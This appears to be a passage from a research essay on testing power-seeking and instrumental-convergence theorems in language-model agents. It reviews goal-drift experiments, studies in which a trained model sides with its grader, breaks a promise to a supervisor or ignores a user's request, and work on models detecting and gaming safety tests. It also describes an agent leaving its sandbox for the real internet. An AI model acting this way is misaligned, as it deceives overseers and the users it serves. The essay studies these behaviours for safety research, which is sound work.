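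Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how well four models from 2024 kept to their goals while managing a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. One cluster of stocks had high profits and high emissions and the other had low profits and low emissions, so a purchase that served one goal worked against the other. The drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent put into the cluster that matched its goal with the share in an undisturbed run. For instance, a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

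In the first experiment, emails and news articles nudged the agent towards a competing goal for 30 simulated quarters without telling it to switch. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the final drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. This comes close to a permutation test with two goals, because the profit condition swaps the assigned and competing goals. A model that responded only to its stated goal should have drifted about equally in both conditions.

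Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models' own preferences or from small differences between the two sets of emails and articles. But they noticed that the nudges worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, aims that developers train into models. A trained disposition seems to have been competing with the prompted goal. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other one, significantly reduced the drift for every model.

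In a second experiment, the agent had the emissions goal but first pursued profit as a means to it. Once the fund reached a target, the agent was supposed to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Models generally drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters and with added pressure, it often failed to sell the ones it already held, which gave it a score of 0.72.

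Follow-up tests suggest that an agent keeps holding profitable stocks after its final goal has stopped calling for them because of what is in its transcript, rather than because it has acquired a preference for resources. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most of this drift went away. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of these turns increased. When they emptied the transcript but kept the portfolio and the system prompt, a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift.

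The agents seem to have continued a pattern in their own transcripts. Arike and colleagues treat the random-string test as only suggestive, since most of its correlations were not statistically significant. But it is a reason to interpret long runs carefully, because an agent that accumulates resources late in a run may be copying its earlier actions instead of working out what its goal requires. The four models are old, so the results are weak evidence about how long current agents can keep pursuing a goal.

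### Reward-seeking as a rival goal

A model can also follow its prompt perfectly while aiming at something else. In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores outputs, and most graders reward doing what the prompt asks. So a model that aims to satisfy the grader will usually behave just like a model that aims to do the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model sides with its grader over another party. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences reversed. If the behaviour of the two copies differs in the direction of the grader's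 supposed preferences, the model is siding with the grader. Most of the preferences concerned coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that version, noting that the original model already favoured the grader.

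They then tested four snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The effect extended to honesty in a task where the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then can't complete its assignment without breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they described the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

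For a model like the late snapshot, the probability of a choice depends on both the stated values θ and the model's belief about what the grader rewards. Shuffling θ directly changes only the stated values. If the model believes that the grader rewards scoring points, it will follow all six Pac-Man prompts and pass as retargetable. If it believes instead that it is in a safety test where the grader rewards accepting shutdown, it may accept shutdown regardless of the stated point values. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The late snapshot explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader.

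They planted beliefs through training partly out of concern that a capable model reading about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. A prompt that offers 10 points for being shut down looks at least as much like a test.

Training can make a tendency more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality determined each action's reward, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general framework for measuring which training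 pressures make a trait more or less common.

Attention to the grader could plausibly spread this way, because it helps in almost any training environment. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts very rare. Training a model to cheat on tests also seems to encourage attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat, using one of the coding-style preferences. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, from 2 to 15 points.

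Not every model that goes through reinforcement learning ends up this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developers published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues found that instrumental reasoning in the same model family was rarer after reinforcement learning than before it. How well a prompted goal stands in for a reward function might therefore differ between models, even if they follow ordinary instructions equally well.

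## Whether a text environment has the structure the theorems need

A model that followed its prompted goal perfectly would still be a poor test of the theorems if its environment had the wrong structure. In the hallway world, a short list of states and moves determines everything that can happen, but text environments rarely come with such a list. Instead, a researcher writes a description, software determines how the world responds to each action, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned in training about offices, computers or mazes.

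The table shows whether each structural assumption holds in a typical text setting, such as an agent working through an inbox. Not every theorem needs every assumption. "Known dynamics" is not a stated condition of any theorem, but an optimal policy is the best one for the world as it actually works, so an agent that is wrong about what its actions do may well not follow that policy.

| Assumption | Verdict for text settings | What a researcher can do |
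|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Holds, but the number depends on what counts as a state | Define states as situations, not transcripts |
| Full observability | Usually fails, because the agent sees only part of the world | List every outcome in the prompt |
| Known dynamics | Usually fails, because the agent has to guess what some actions do | State the result of each action |
| Futures that do not overlap | Usually fails, because the agent can undo or postpone most choices | Make the choice under test permanent |
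| A larger set that contains a copy of the smaller | Rarely holds exactly | Build all options from one template and remove chance |
| Terminal states that really end the episode | Often fails, because the agent's work outlasts it | Make shutdown a single outcome with nothing after it |

### What counts as a state

A text environment easily meets the first assumption, because text of limited length can take only finitely many forms. Deciding what counts as a state is harder. The state could be the transcript so far, since that is what the model reads. But a transcript only gets longer, so the agent could never return to an earlier state, and the number of outcomes would depend on how the interaction is recorded.

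In the example of the robot with two buttons, changing only what the software logs changes how often "off" is the best first press. If the software logs all three presses, neither button has an advantage as the first press. If it stops logging once the robot is off, there are only four possible logs, and just one begins with "off". Pressing "off" first is then best in only a quarter of the ways to assign four different values to those logs.

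Thorstad makes a related objection by replacing the single "off" state in the hallway world with "Dreamland", a network of states that the robot can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of either room, and most goals then favour entering it. (Three states are enough if the robot can also stay put in each.) Thorstad sees a dilemma. If most agents really would go to Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

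For a language model with an ordinary prompt, the second answer seems right. Splitting "the session ends" into ten archive folders shouldn't make ending the session ten times as attractive. The objection is weaker if the prompt gives each folder its own number of points, because the folders then differ in a way that matters to the goal.

### Hidden information and chance

Hidden information can remove options. Suppose an agent can take outcome *a* or open one of two folders, one containing *b* and the other *c*. If labels show which folder holds which outcome, opening a folder is the better choice in four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes. Without labels, the agent has to pick a folder at random, so its expected value is the average of *b* and *c*, and taking *a* is better in four of the six.

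Turner once thought extending the theorems beyond MDPs would be very hard, but a year later described a version in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* that doesn't assume the agent sees the full state. This version helps with text worlds only if the researcher counts the right options. For example, an agent choosing between two unlabelled folders can't tell which outcome each leads to, so the researcher should count them as one gamble rather than two outcomes.

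Random events can stop the theorems from applying even when the agent can see everything. The copying condition requires probabilities to match exactly, and critics who debated the theorems with Turner online objected that this rules out most worlds with random events. For example, if Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, no policy could reach a particular final screen with certainty, and the corollary about avoiding "game over" would not apply. Turner replied that worlds which almost have the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems. Turner and colleagues leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work.

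A small example shows how far that reply holds. Action A leads to outcome *a* for certain. Action B lets the agent choose *b* or *c*, but 3% of the time it fails and produces *d*. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into one with a probability of 97%, so the theorems give no guarantee. Yet if the four outcomes are assigned the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, B is better in 16 of the 24 possible assignments, the same number as without the failures. If the values are 10, 9.9, 0 and −1000, A is better in 14 of the 24, compared with 8 without the failures, mostly because a 3% risk of −1000 outweighs any advantage B could have.

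Turner's reply therefore holds for goals with moderate values. When chance is involved, the result is no longer guaranteed for every orbit, and it is most likely to fail for goals with a catastrophic outcome. A researcher can avoid this problem by scripting the environment so that each action always gets the same response. Uneven options are harder to fix, because real tasks seldom offer two sets of outcomes where one is a copy of the other plus extras. Where neither set contains a copy of the other, the theorems don't rank them, which fits Tarsney's view that many of an agent's options can't be ranked by power.

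### Cycles and moves the agent can undo

The critics' other main objection concerned worlds where the agent can wait in place or go back. For example, a driver on a one-way street passes five parking spaces, the last of them in a scrapyard, and at each one can park for good or drive on. The first space has the most POWER. But if the five spaces have different rewards and only the long run matters, the driver should stay in the first space in only a fifth of the possible arrangements of rewards, and should otherwise drive on.

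Turner answered that the scrapyard is also the best space in only a fifth of the arrangements, so under most goals the agent still avoids ending up there. Both sides are right, because the result about where agents end up still holds but doesn't predict the next move. An agent that stays put for now can still reach some of the same parking spaces as one that drives on.

Reversible actions cause the same difficulty. If an agent can take one action, undo it and then take another, it can reach everything after the first action that it could reach after the second. Office work is full of such actions. An agent can close a folder it has opened, delete a draft or move a meeting back, and the theorems give no reason to expect one of these over another. Turner and colleagues advise care here, and say their results do predict a choice at forks where the actions are irreversible. An experimenter can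 either build such a fork or score only where the agent ends up.

### The vase

Turner and colleagues also apply their option-keeping result to a robot moving through a room with a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking the vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options. One critic objected that a robot whose goal is indifferent to the vase has no reason to spare it, and that for every goal favouring an intact vase there is a matching goal favouring a broken one. Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately. A robot that spares the vase can still break it later, so it has strictly more options.

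Whether that extra option matters depends on what else the robot can do with the vase. Suppose the vase is either intact or broken, and the robot can break it now, break it later or leave it alone. At any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, a robot that prefers the vase broken should break it at once, so breaking it later is never the single best plan. Swapping the values of "intact" and "broken" then pairs each goal that favors breaking the vase with one that favors leaving it intact, so there is no overall tendency toward either.

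If the robot can also permanently fill an intact vase with flowers, there are three lasting outcomes, and over a long horizon only one of them requires breaking the vase now. If the three outcomes have different values, sparing the vase is best in two thirds of the ways to assign those values to the outcomes. So Turner's claim is correct, but it implies an advantage for sparing the vase only if an intact vase can be used for something besides being broken later.

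The objection still holds for indifferent goals, which enter neither count because the two actions tie. Such goals are the normal case in a text setting. "Sort the invoices by date" puts no value on the vase, so whether the model spares it will depend on which route is quicker and on what the model learned in training about other people's property.

### An office assistant as a state graph

Many office scenarios have the same gap. Suppose an assistant has finished a report and can send it to client A, B or C. It can't recall the report once sent, and it can close its own account at any time. A researcher might treat "account closed" as the shutdown state and predict that most goals avoid it.

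To draw the graph, we need to record where the report is (unsent, or with one of the three clients) and whether the account is open. That makes eight states, and the assistant can remain in any of them. Four of them have the account closed, because a client who has received the report still has it after the account closes. Swapping each open state with its closed counterpart turns every goal that favours ending up open into one that favours ending up closed, so there are equally many of each and the predicted tendency to keep the account open disappears.

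The assumption about terminal states fails. Closing the account stops the assistant from acting, but it doesn't merge all the outcomes into one. The futures also overlap, since an assistant that prefers to end up with a closed account can leave it open now and close it later. And if its goal is only to get the report to client A, it has no reason to care about the account after sending the report. Similarly, in the task from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues where a virtual machine is about to go out of service, the agent has met its goal once it has submitted its analyses, whether or not the machine stays in service.

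Three changes repair the scenario:

1. Closing the account deletes the report, so there is only one outcome with a closed account.
2. Keeping the account open commits the assistant to sending the report to one of the three clients, after which the scenario ends.
3. The prompt lists the four endings, says which choices lead to each, and assigns them 15, 10, 5 and 0 points, to be counted once at the end.

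The assistant can now either close the account, which leads to one ending, or keep it open, which leaves three endings available. Closing the account is best in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the points to the endings, and keeping it open is best in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees a ratio of at least three to one in every orbit for an agent that chooses by expected value. But no real office works this way, and the scenario now reads like a board game.

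### Names that carry meaning

Renaming states such as "account closed" and "sent to client A" changes nothing in the mathematics. But a language model was trained on many texts in which being shut down is frightening or sad, and on others in which a good assistant accepts it calmly, so the wording alone could make the model more or less likely to choose shutdown.

A researcher can measure this by relabelling the endings. The researcher runs the same 24 prompts with the original names, with neutral names such as K, L, M and N, and with two names swapped, so that the single ending is "sent to client A" and "account closed" is one of the group of three. The first choice should be between "option 1" and "option 2" in every version, since a prompt that said "keep the account open" and then offered "account closed" would make no sense. The table shows how often three hypothetical models would choose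 the single ending.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the points | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Deducts 6 points from any ending called "account closed" | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Deducts 6 points from whichever ending stands alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original names, the second and third models look identical, and both seem to avoid shutdown very strongly. Changing the names shows that the second is reacting to a phrase, while the third tends to keep its options open regardless of the points, so neither chooses as the theorems' optimal agent would.

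Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a looser control on wording. For each task, they added existential language to a high-stakes version without changing the mechanics. They found that this framing had far less effect than blocking the honest route to finishing the task. This is some evidence that dramatic wording doesn't drive their results, although the control changes the tone of the task and not the names of the outcomes.

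Neutral names also have a drawback, because a choice between K and L looks like a logic puzzle and a model may treat it as one.

### When the model thinks it is in a test

Turner now emphasizes the agent much more than the environment. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that reality determines which results are possible and what trade-offs they involve, but not which plan an agent will pick. That depends on "AI psychology", Turner's term for anything that affects how the AI computes its next action.

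Whether a text environment has the required structure depends partly on what the model believes about its situation. A model that takes the repaired office scenario for a test may believe that there are no clients and no account, and that all four endings just end the conversation. The fork in the researcher's graph may then be missing from the graph the model acts on. In that case, the model's choice would depend on whether it tries to earn the points anyway or does what it thinks the tester wants.

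Models can detect the difference between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best probe ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some models' written reasoning also shows signs of this. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described a scenario as likely fictional.

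It is less clear how much this changes what models do. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card, Anthropic's report on the model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated reviewers judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that the system card gives little or no indication of the effect's size or direction. A model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

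The most useful evidence comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation, or an incorrect one, shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

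A result from the following week seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative and come from a few days' work on a single task. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so a model that acts on the purpose of a test could respond to the line even if knowing that it was being tested made no difference.

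Adapting Hsu and Arnesen's method, researchers can test whether the model's guesses about the tester affect its choices by varying the stated purpose. They can run the same 24 prompts with no purpose given, with a line saying that the test is about following the points, and with a line saying that it is about accepting shutdown. If the model's choices follow the points in all three versions, its guesses about the tester probably don't determine them. This is a better control than discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, which wouldn't solve the problem. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment" as signs of test awareness, but such remarks are accurate in a scenario with four endings and a table of points, and discarding those runs could leave very few.

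## The first prediction: preferring states with more options

The repaired office scenario offers the kind of choice that the first prediction is about: one action leads only to outcome D, and the other leads to a later choice between A, B and C. An agent that takes the second action keeps more options open, but there are several ways to measure "options", and they sometimes give different results.

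### Four things to measure

The simplest measure is the number of outcomes the agent can still reach, which is three before the later choice and one at D. POWER and empowerment rank the two states the same way. With random rewards between 0 and 1, and only the long run counting, POWER is 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. Empowerment is 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of three) and 0.

Small changes to the fork affect these measures differently. Suppose the software picks A, B or C at random and the agent cannot choose. Three outcomes are still reachable, but POWER drops to 1/2 and empowerment to 0. Now suppose the agent can choose, but A, B and C are archive folders that are equally valuable under every goal being considered. Empowerment returns to 1.58 bits, but POWER stays at 1/2 because choosing a folder doesn't help with any of those goals.

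The fourth quantity is how much the agent values options for their own sake, which is a property of the agent rather than the state. An agent that values options this way would accept a worse result on its stated goal to keep more of them. The theorems don't assume this preference. Their optimal agent chooses the larger set of options whenever that set contains the best outcome, which it does more often than not.

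Extra options also have to be worth choosing under some goal. Tarsney describes an agent that can go up, which gives it three outcomes with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or go down, where it can choose among more gambles. It goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so an agent with random preferences is no more likely to go down. A mixture of gambles is never better than all of them, so adding a button for "pick A, B or C at random" would add an option on one side of the fork without giving an agent with any goal a new reason to go that way.

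### Twenty-four prompts and what different agents would score

A researcher can run the test by reusing the 24 prompts from the repaired office scenario, with their values of 15, 10, 5 and 0, and asking the agent to finish with as many points as possible. D is worth the most in six of the prompts, and A, B or C is worth the most in the other 18. The two sides share no outcomes, so the test avoids the complication from the detour counterexample, where the state with more POWER was usually the wrong place to go.

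How often an agent takes the larger set is hard to interpret without also knowing how often it ends up with the highest value.

| Agent | Takes the larger set (of 24) | Ends with the highest value (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the points | 18 | 24 |
| Flips a coin at the fork, then takes the best outcome left | 12 on average | 12 on average |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 18 on average | 6 on average |
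| Aims for the lowest value | 18 | 0 |
| Compares D with the average of A, B and C | 12 | 18 |
| Always takes the larger set, then the best outcome in it | 24 | 18 |

Three very different agents score 18 in the first column because this is the expected score of any agent that chooses among the outcomes by their values alone. Such an agent has a fixed chance of picking the highest value, a fixed chance of picking the second highest, and so on, and these chances add up to 1. Each value belongs to D in exactly six prompts, so the expected number of times the agent picks D is six times the sum of the chances, which is 6. The expected number for the larger set is therefore 18, whether the agent is good at getting points, bad at it or indifferent to them.

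An average above 18 therefore means that something other than the points is influencing the agent. It might be the names of the outcomes, the order in which the prompt lists them, or a preference for the larger set. The researcher can check for the influence of names by relabelling the outcomes. A score of 24 doesn't contradict Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because the three-to-one ratio is only a minimum, but the theorem's mechanism doesn't explain it. The mechanism relies on the better outcome usually being in the larger set, and in six of the prompts it isn't.

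A model could average below 18, and so fail the test, without being averse to having options. The agent in the fifth row, for example, follows the points but doesn't anticipate its own later choice, so it treats the larger set as if the outcome would be picked at random. When D is worth 10, the other three outcomes average 6.7, so it takes D even though it could have had 15. It scores 12, the same as the coin-flipper, but it reaches the highest value more often and always makes the same mistake.

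The theorem is instead about the number of prompts under which the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. An agent that picks outcomes at random chooses the larger set three quarters of the time under every prompt, so the count is 24 to 0 in favour of the larger set. This count is correct by Turner and Tadepalli's definition, but a researcher who reported only this number could easily mistake random choice for a strong preference for more options.

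One pass through the 24 prompts isn't enough, because the agent that picks outcomes at random would take the larger set 21 times or more in about one pass out of nine. Running each prompt 20 times takes 480 short runs and reduces the standard deviation of that agent's score per 24 prompts from about 2.1 to about 0.5.

The gaps between the values also affect whether the test detects a preference for options. Suppose a model treats keeping its options open as worth an extra 3 points. With values of 15, 10, 5 and 0, it still takes D whenever D is worth 15, because the best alternative comes to only 13. It therefore scores 18, the same as an agent that simply follows the points. If the researcher changes the 10 to a 14, the best alternative comes to 17 and the model scores 24, while the other agent still scores 18. Repeating the test with narrower and wider gaps would show how many points, if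 any, a model will give up for options.

### The search for a direct test

No published experiment appears to have put a language model at an irreversible fork like this one and permuted its goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the formal work on power-seeking: the two sets of theorems by Turner and coauthors, the extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, and POWERplay, a toolkit from the company Gladstone AI that measures power-seeking incentives for reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds (simple worlds made of squares). Clark concludes only that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in those settings.

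Tests on language models usually report how often some behaviour occurs. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models system administration tasks, and a judge model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of them. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the scores and left 40 cases. Models readily sought power when the researchers explicitly directed them towards instrumental goals, so the low rate doesn't just mean that the test couldn't detect it. But the theorems don't predict the share of tasks in which an agent should seek power, so 1.82% can't be compared with a predicted rate. The same is true of the 5.1% that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found. They varied monitoring, permission, stakes and how useful the behaviour was, which helps to explain why it occurs, but none of these changes permutes the agent's goal.

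Some experiments come close to permuting goals, but without a fork. "Reach this square" is a reward function with a 1 on one square and a 0 on all the others, and its orbit is the same instruction for every square on the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to walk to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change how well the agent did. This is modest evidence that the agent follows its stated goal wherever the goal is. It doesn't test whether the agent prefers states with more options, because an agent that walks the wrong way in a maze can walk back.

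### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also ran what may be the closest test of whether a model pursues useful objects for their own sake. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

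A key without a door adds no reachable outcomes, so it adds no POWER. An agent that takes a detour to get one resembles the agent in the last row of the table, which takes the larger set even when D is worth more. But the prompt's explanation of keys and doors may have suggested that the key mattered, or the agent may have gone for the key because a K stands out on a map made mostly of walls and empty squares. A useless object unrelated to doors, such as a flower, would make a good control. For the maze with two routes, the 67.3% should be compared with how often the agent takes the same route when there is no key on it, because the model may tend to turn left anyway.

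The agent also reached the goal slightly less often with the key on the map (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%). With about a hundred runs of each kind, a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

### Little Alchemy 2

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studies *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which some choices open up far more possibilities than others. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. The element "human", for example, leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so random guessing soon stops working.

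Pan and colleagues gave four models the rules, the elements found so far and the history of earlier attempts, and let each model make 500 attempts. They compared the results with data from 29,493 human players.

| Player | Average elements discovered in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

They then asked what predicted whether a player would choose a given element. One candidate was uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has seldom tried. Another was what they call empowerment, an estimate of how many further discoveries an element will lead to. This is closer to a count of reachable outcomes than to the information-theoretic quantity of the same name. The weight on empowerment was near zero for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, significantly lower than for humans. For o1 it was higher than for humans.

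Every player had the same goal, which was to discover as many elements as possible. An element that leads to 83 others directly serves that goal, so any competent agent would choose it. The results therefore don't show that o1 likes having options and the others don't. To test the first prediction, researchers would have to give the models many different goals, such as making a sword or making bread, and see whether they still favoured elements with more uses. Even then, no choice in the game would rule out other options, because players keep every element they discover and a poor choice only wastes one attempt.

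Other results in the paper suggest a difference in skill. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit hints about strategy in its prompt, its average rose only to 43 elements, which was not a significant improvement. Inside Llama 3.1 70B, the activity that best predicted the model's choice was in the first layer, while the activity most closely related to empowerment was in layer 72. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model chooses before it has computed which elements have the most potential. DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 reasons at length before answering, did about as well as humans.

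The weight for o1 may also be somewhat inflated. The estimate of an element's empowerment went up whenever a player used it to make something new. A player that reused whatever had just worked would therefore seem to be choosing empowering elements, and o1 succeeded far more often than the others.

These models are all old now. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a different task, in which players choose their own goals. They found that the models' choices differed substantially from people's. So we shouldn't expect a model to explore as humans do in one exploration game just because it matches or outperforms them in another.

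### Measuring empowerment in text

Researchers can now estimate information-theoretic empowerment for language-model agents as well. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates how much an agent's current action reveals about the state of the world at a randomly chosen later time, beyond what the current state already reveals. This quantity is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what happens later.

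Calculating empowerment by counting doesn't work well in text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would be counted as different states. EELMA instead converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns to pick out the true later observation from decoys taken from other runs, once using only the current observation and once using both the current observation and the action. EELMA estimates empowerment as the average difference between the two scores.

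Song and colleagues checked the method in two worlds small enough for them to calculate the true values. In a five-by-five gridworld, boxes trapped the agent, left a route open or could be pushed aside. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent moved four disks between three rods. The estimates ranked the states much as the true values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The method was less reliable when another model reworded the descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi. In one comparison, the estimated average was 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295.

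EELMA measures *effective* empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does, whereas classical empowerment measures how much control the agent would have if it made the best possible use of its available actions. Suppose we pool an agent's choices at the fork over the 24 prompts and measure how much its first action reveals about the final outcome. The answer is 0 bits for an agent that always takes the larger set, because its action is predictable. It is 0.81 bits for an agent that follows the points and 1 bit, the highest possible value for two actions, for one that flips a coin. The agent that most reliably keeps its options open therefore gets the lowest score at the fork.

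Song and colleagues hypothesize that empowerment tracks general capability, and they don't present it as a measure of preference. Most of their results fit this hypothesis. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment in the gridworld fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and the agents' performance also fell. In three of four areas of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the correlation between empowerment and performance was between 0.83 and 0.94.

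The exceptions show how a model can score high without being skilled or seeking power. In the imitation of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test environment for the real internet in about 40% of its runs. It saw a wide variety of pages, which raised its score, but it did badly on the task. In a simulated customer-service job where all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones scored higher because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages.

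One case study by Song and colleagues does concern access to resources. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs, and its estimated empowerment was significantly higher when it typed a valid password than when it typed an invalid one. But the agent couldn't do its assigned tasks without logging in, so the method detected the agent gaining control that its instructions gave it a reason to seek. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

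EELMA could still help test the first prediction. In a realistic environment, nobody can list all the outcomes that two actions can lead to, but an estimate of empowerment might help find places where one action leads to much more control than the other. Song and colleagues also chose the goal square or the goal arrangement of disks at random for each run, which amounts to sampling from an orbit. The Tower of Hanoi has no irreversible moves, but pushing a box into a corner of the gridworld may be hard to undo. Their runs might already show whether agents avoid such moves under most goals.

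### What models say they value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of statements from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, without giving it a goal in the prompt. From the answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether models value some states as means to others. They designed 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one process, the first starting state has a 70% chance of leading to the good final state, and the second has a 20% chance. If the good final state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting states only as means should value them at 7 and 2. They measured how far each model's utilities were from the closest set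 of utilities that fits this pattern, and found that the distance was smaller for larger models.

When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the fit was poor even for large models. They take this as evidence that the utilities reflect real causal links between the states. That seems right, but the models may also have learned in training which states usually lead to good outcomes, without working it out for the case at hand. Such a model might value money or access even when its prompted goal makes them useless, much as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key when there was no door.

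These results show that models' stated preferences have some of the structure of means and ends. They don't show that models prefer having more options under most goals, because each model answered according to the preferences it already had. Testing an orbit would require changing the values of the endings, but the researchers inferred those values from the models' answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and compared these ratings with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this didn't change with scale. Larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. POWER doesn't distinguish between coercive and non-coercive power. The models' preferences about power therefore seem to include much that they learned from people, and could affect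 their choices at a fork whose options sound coercive.

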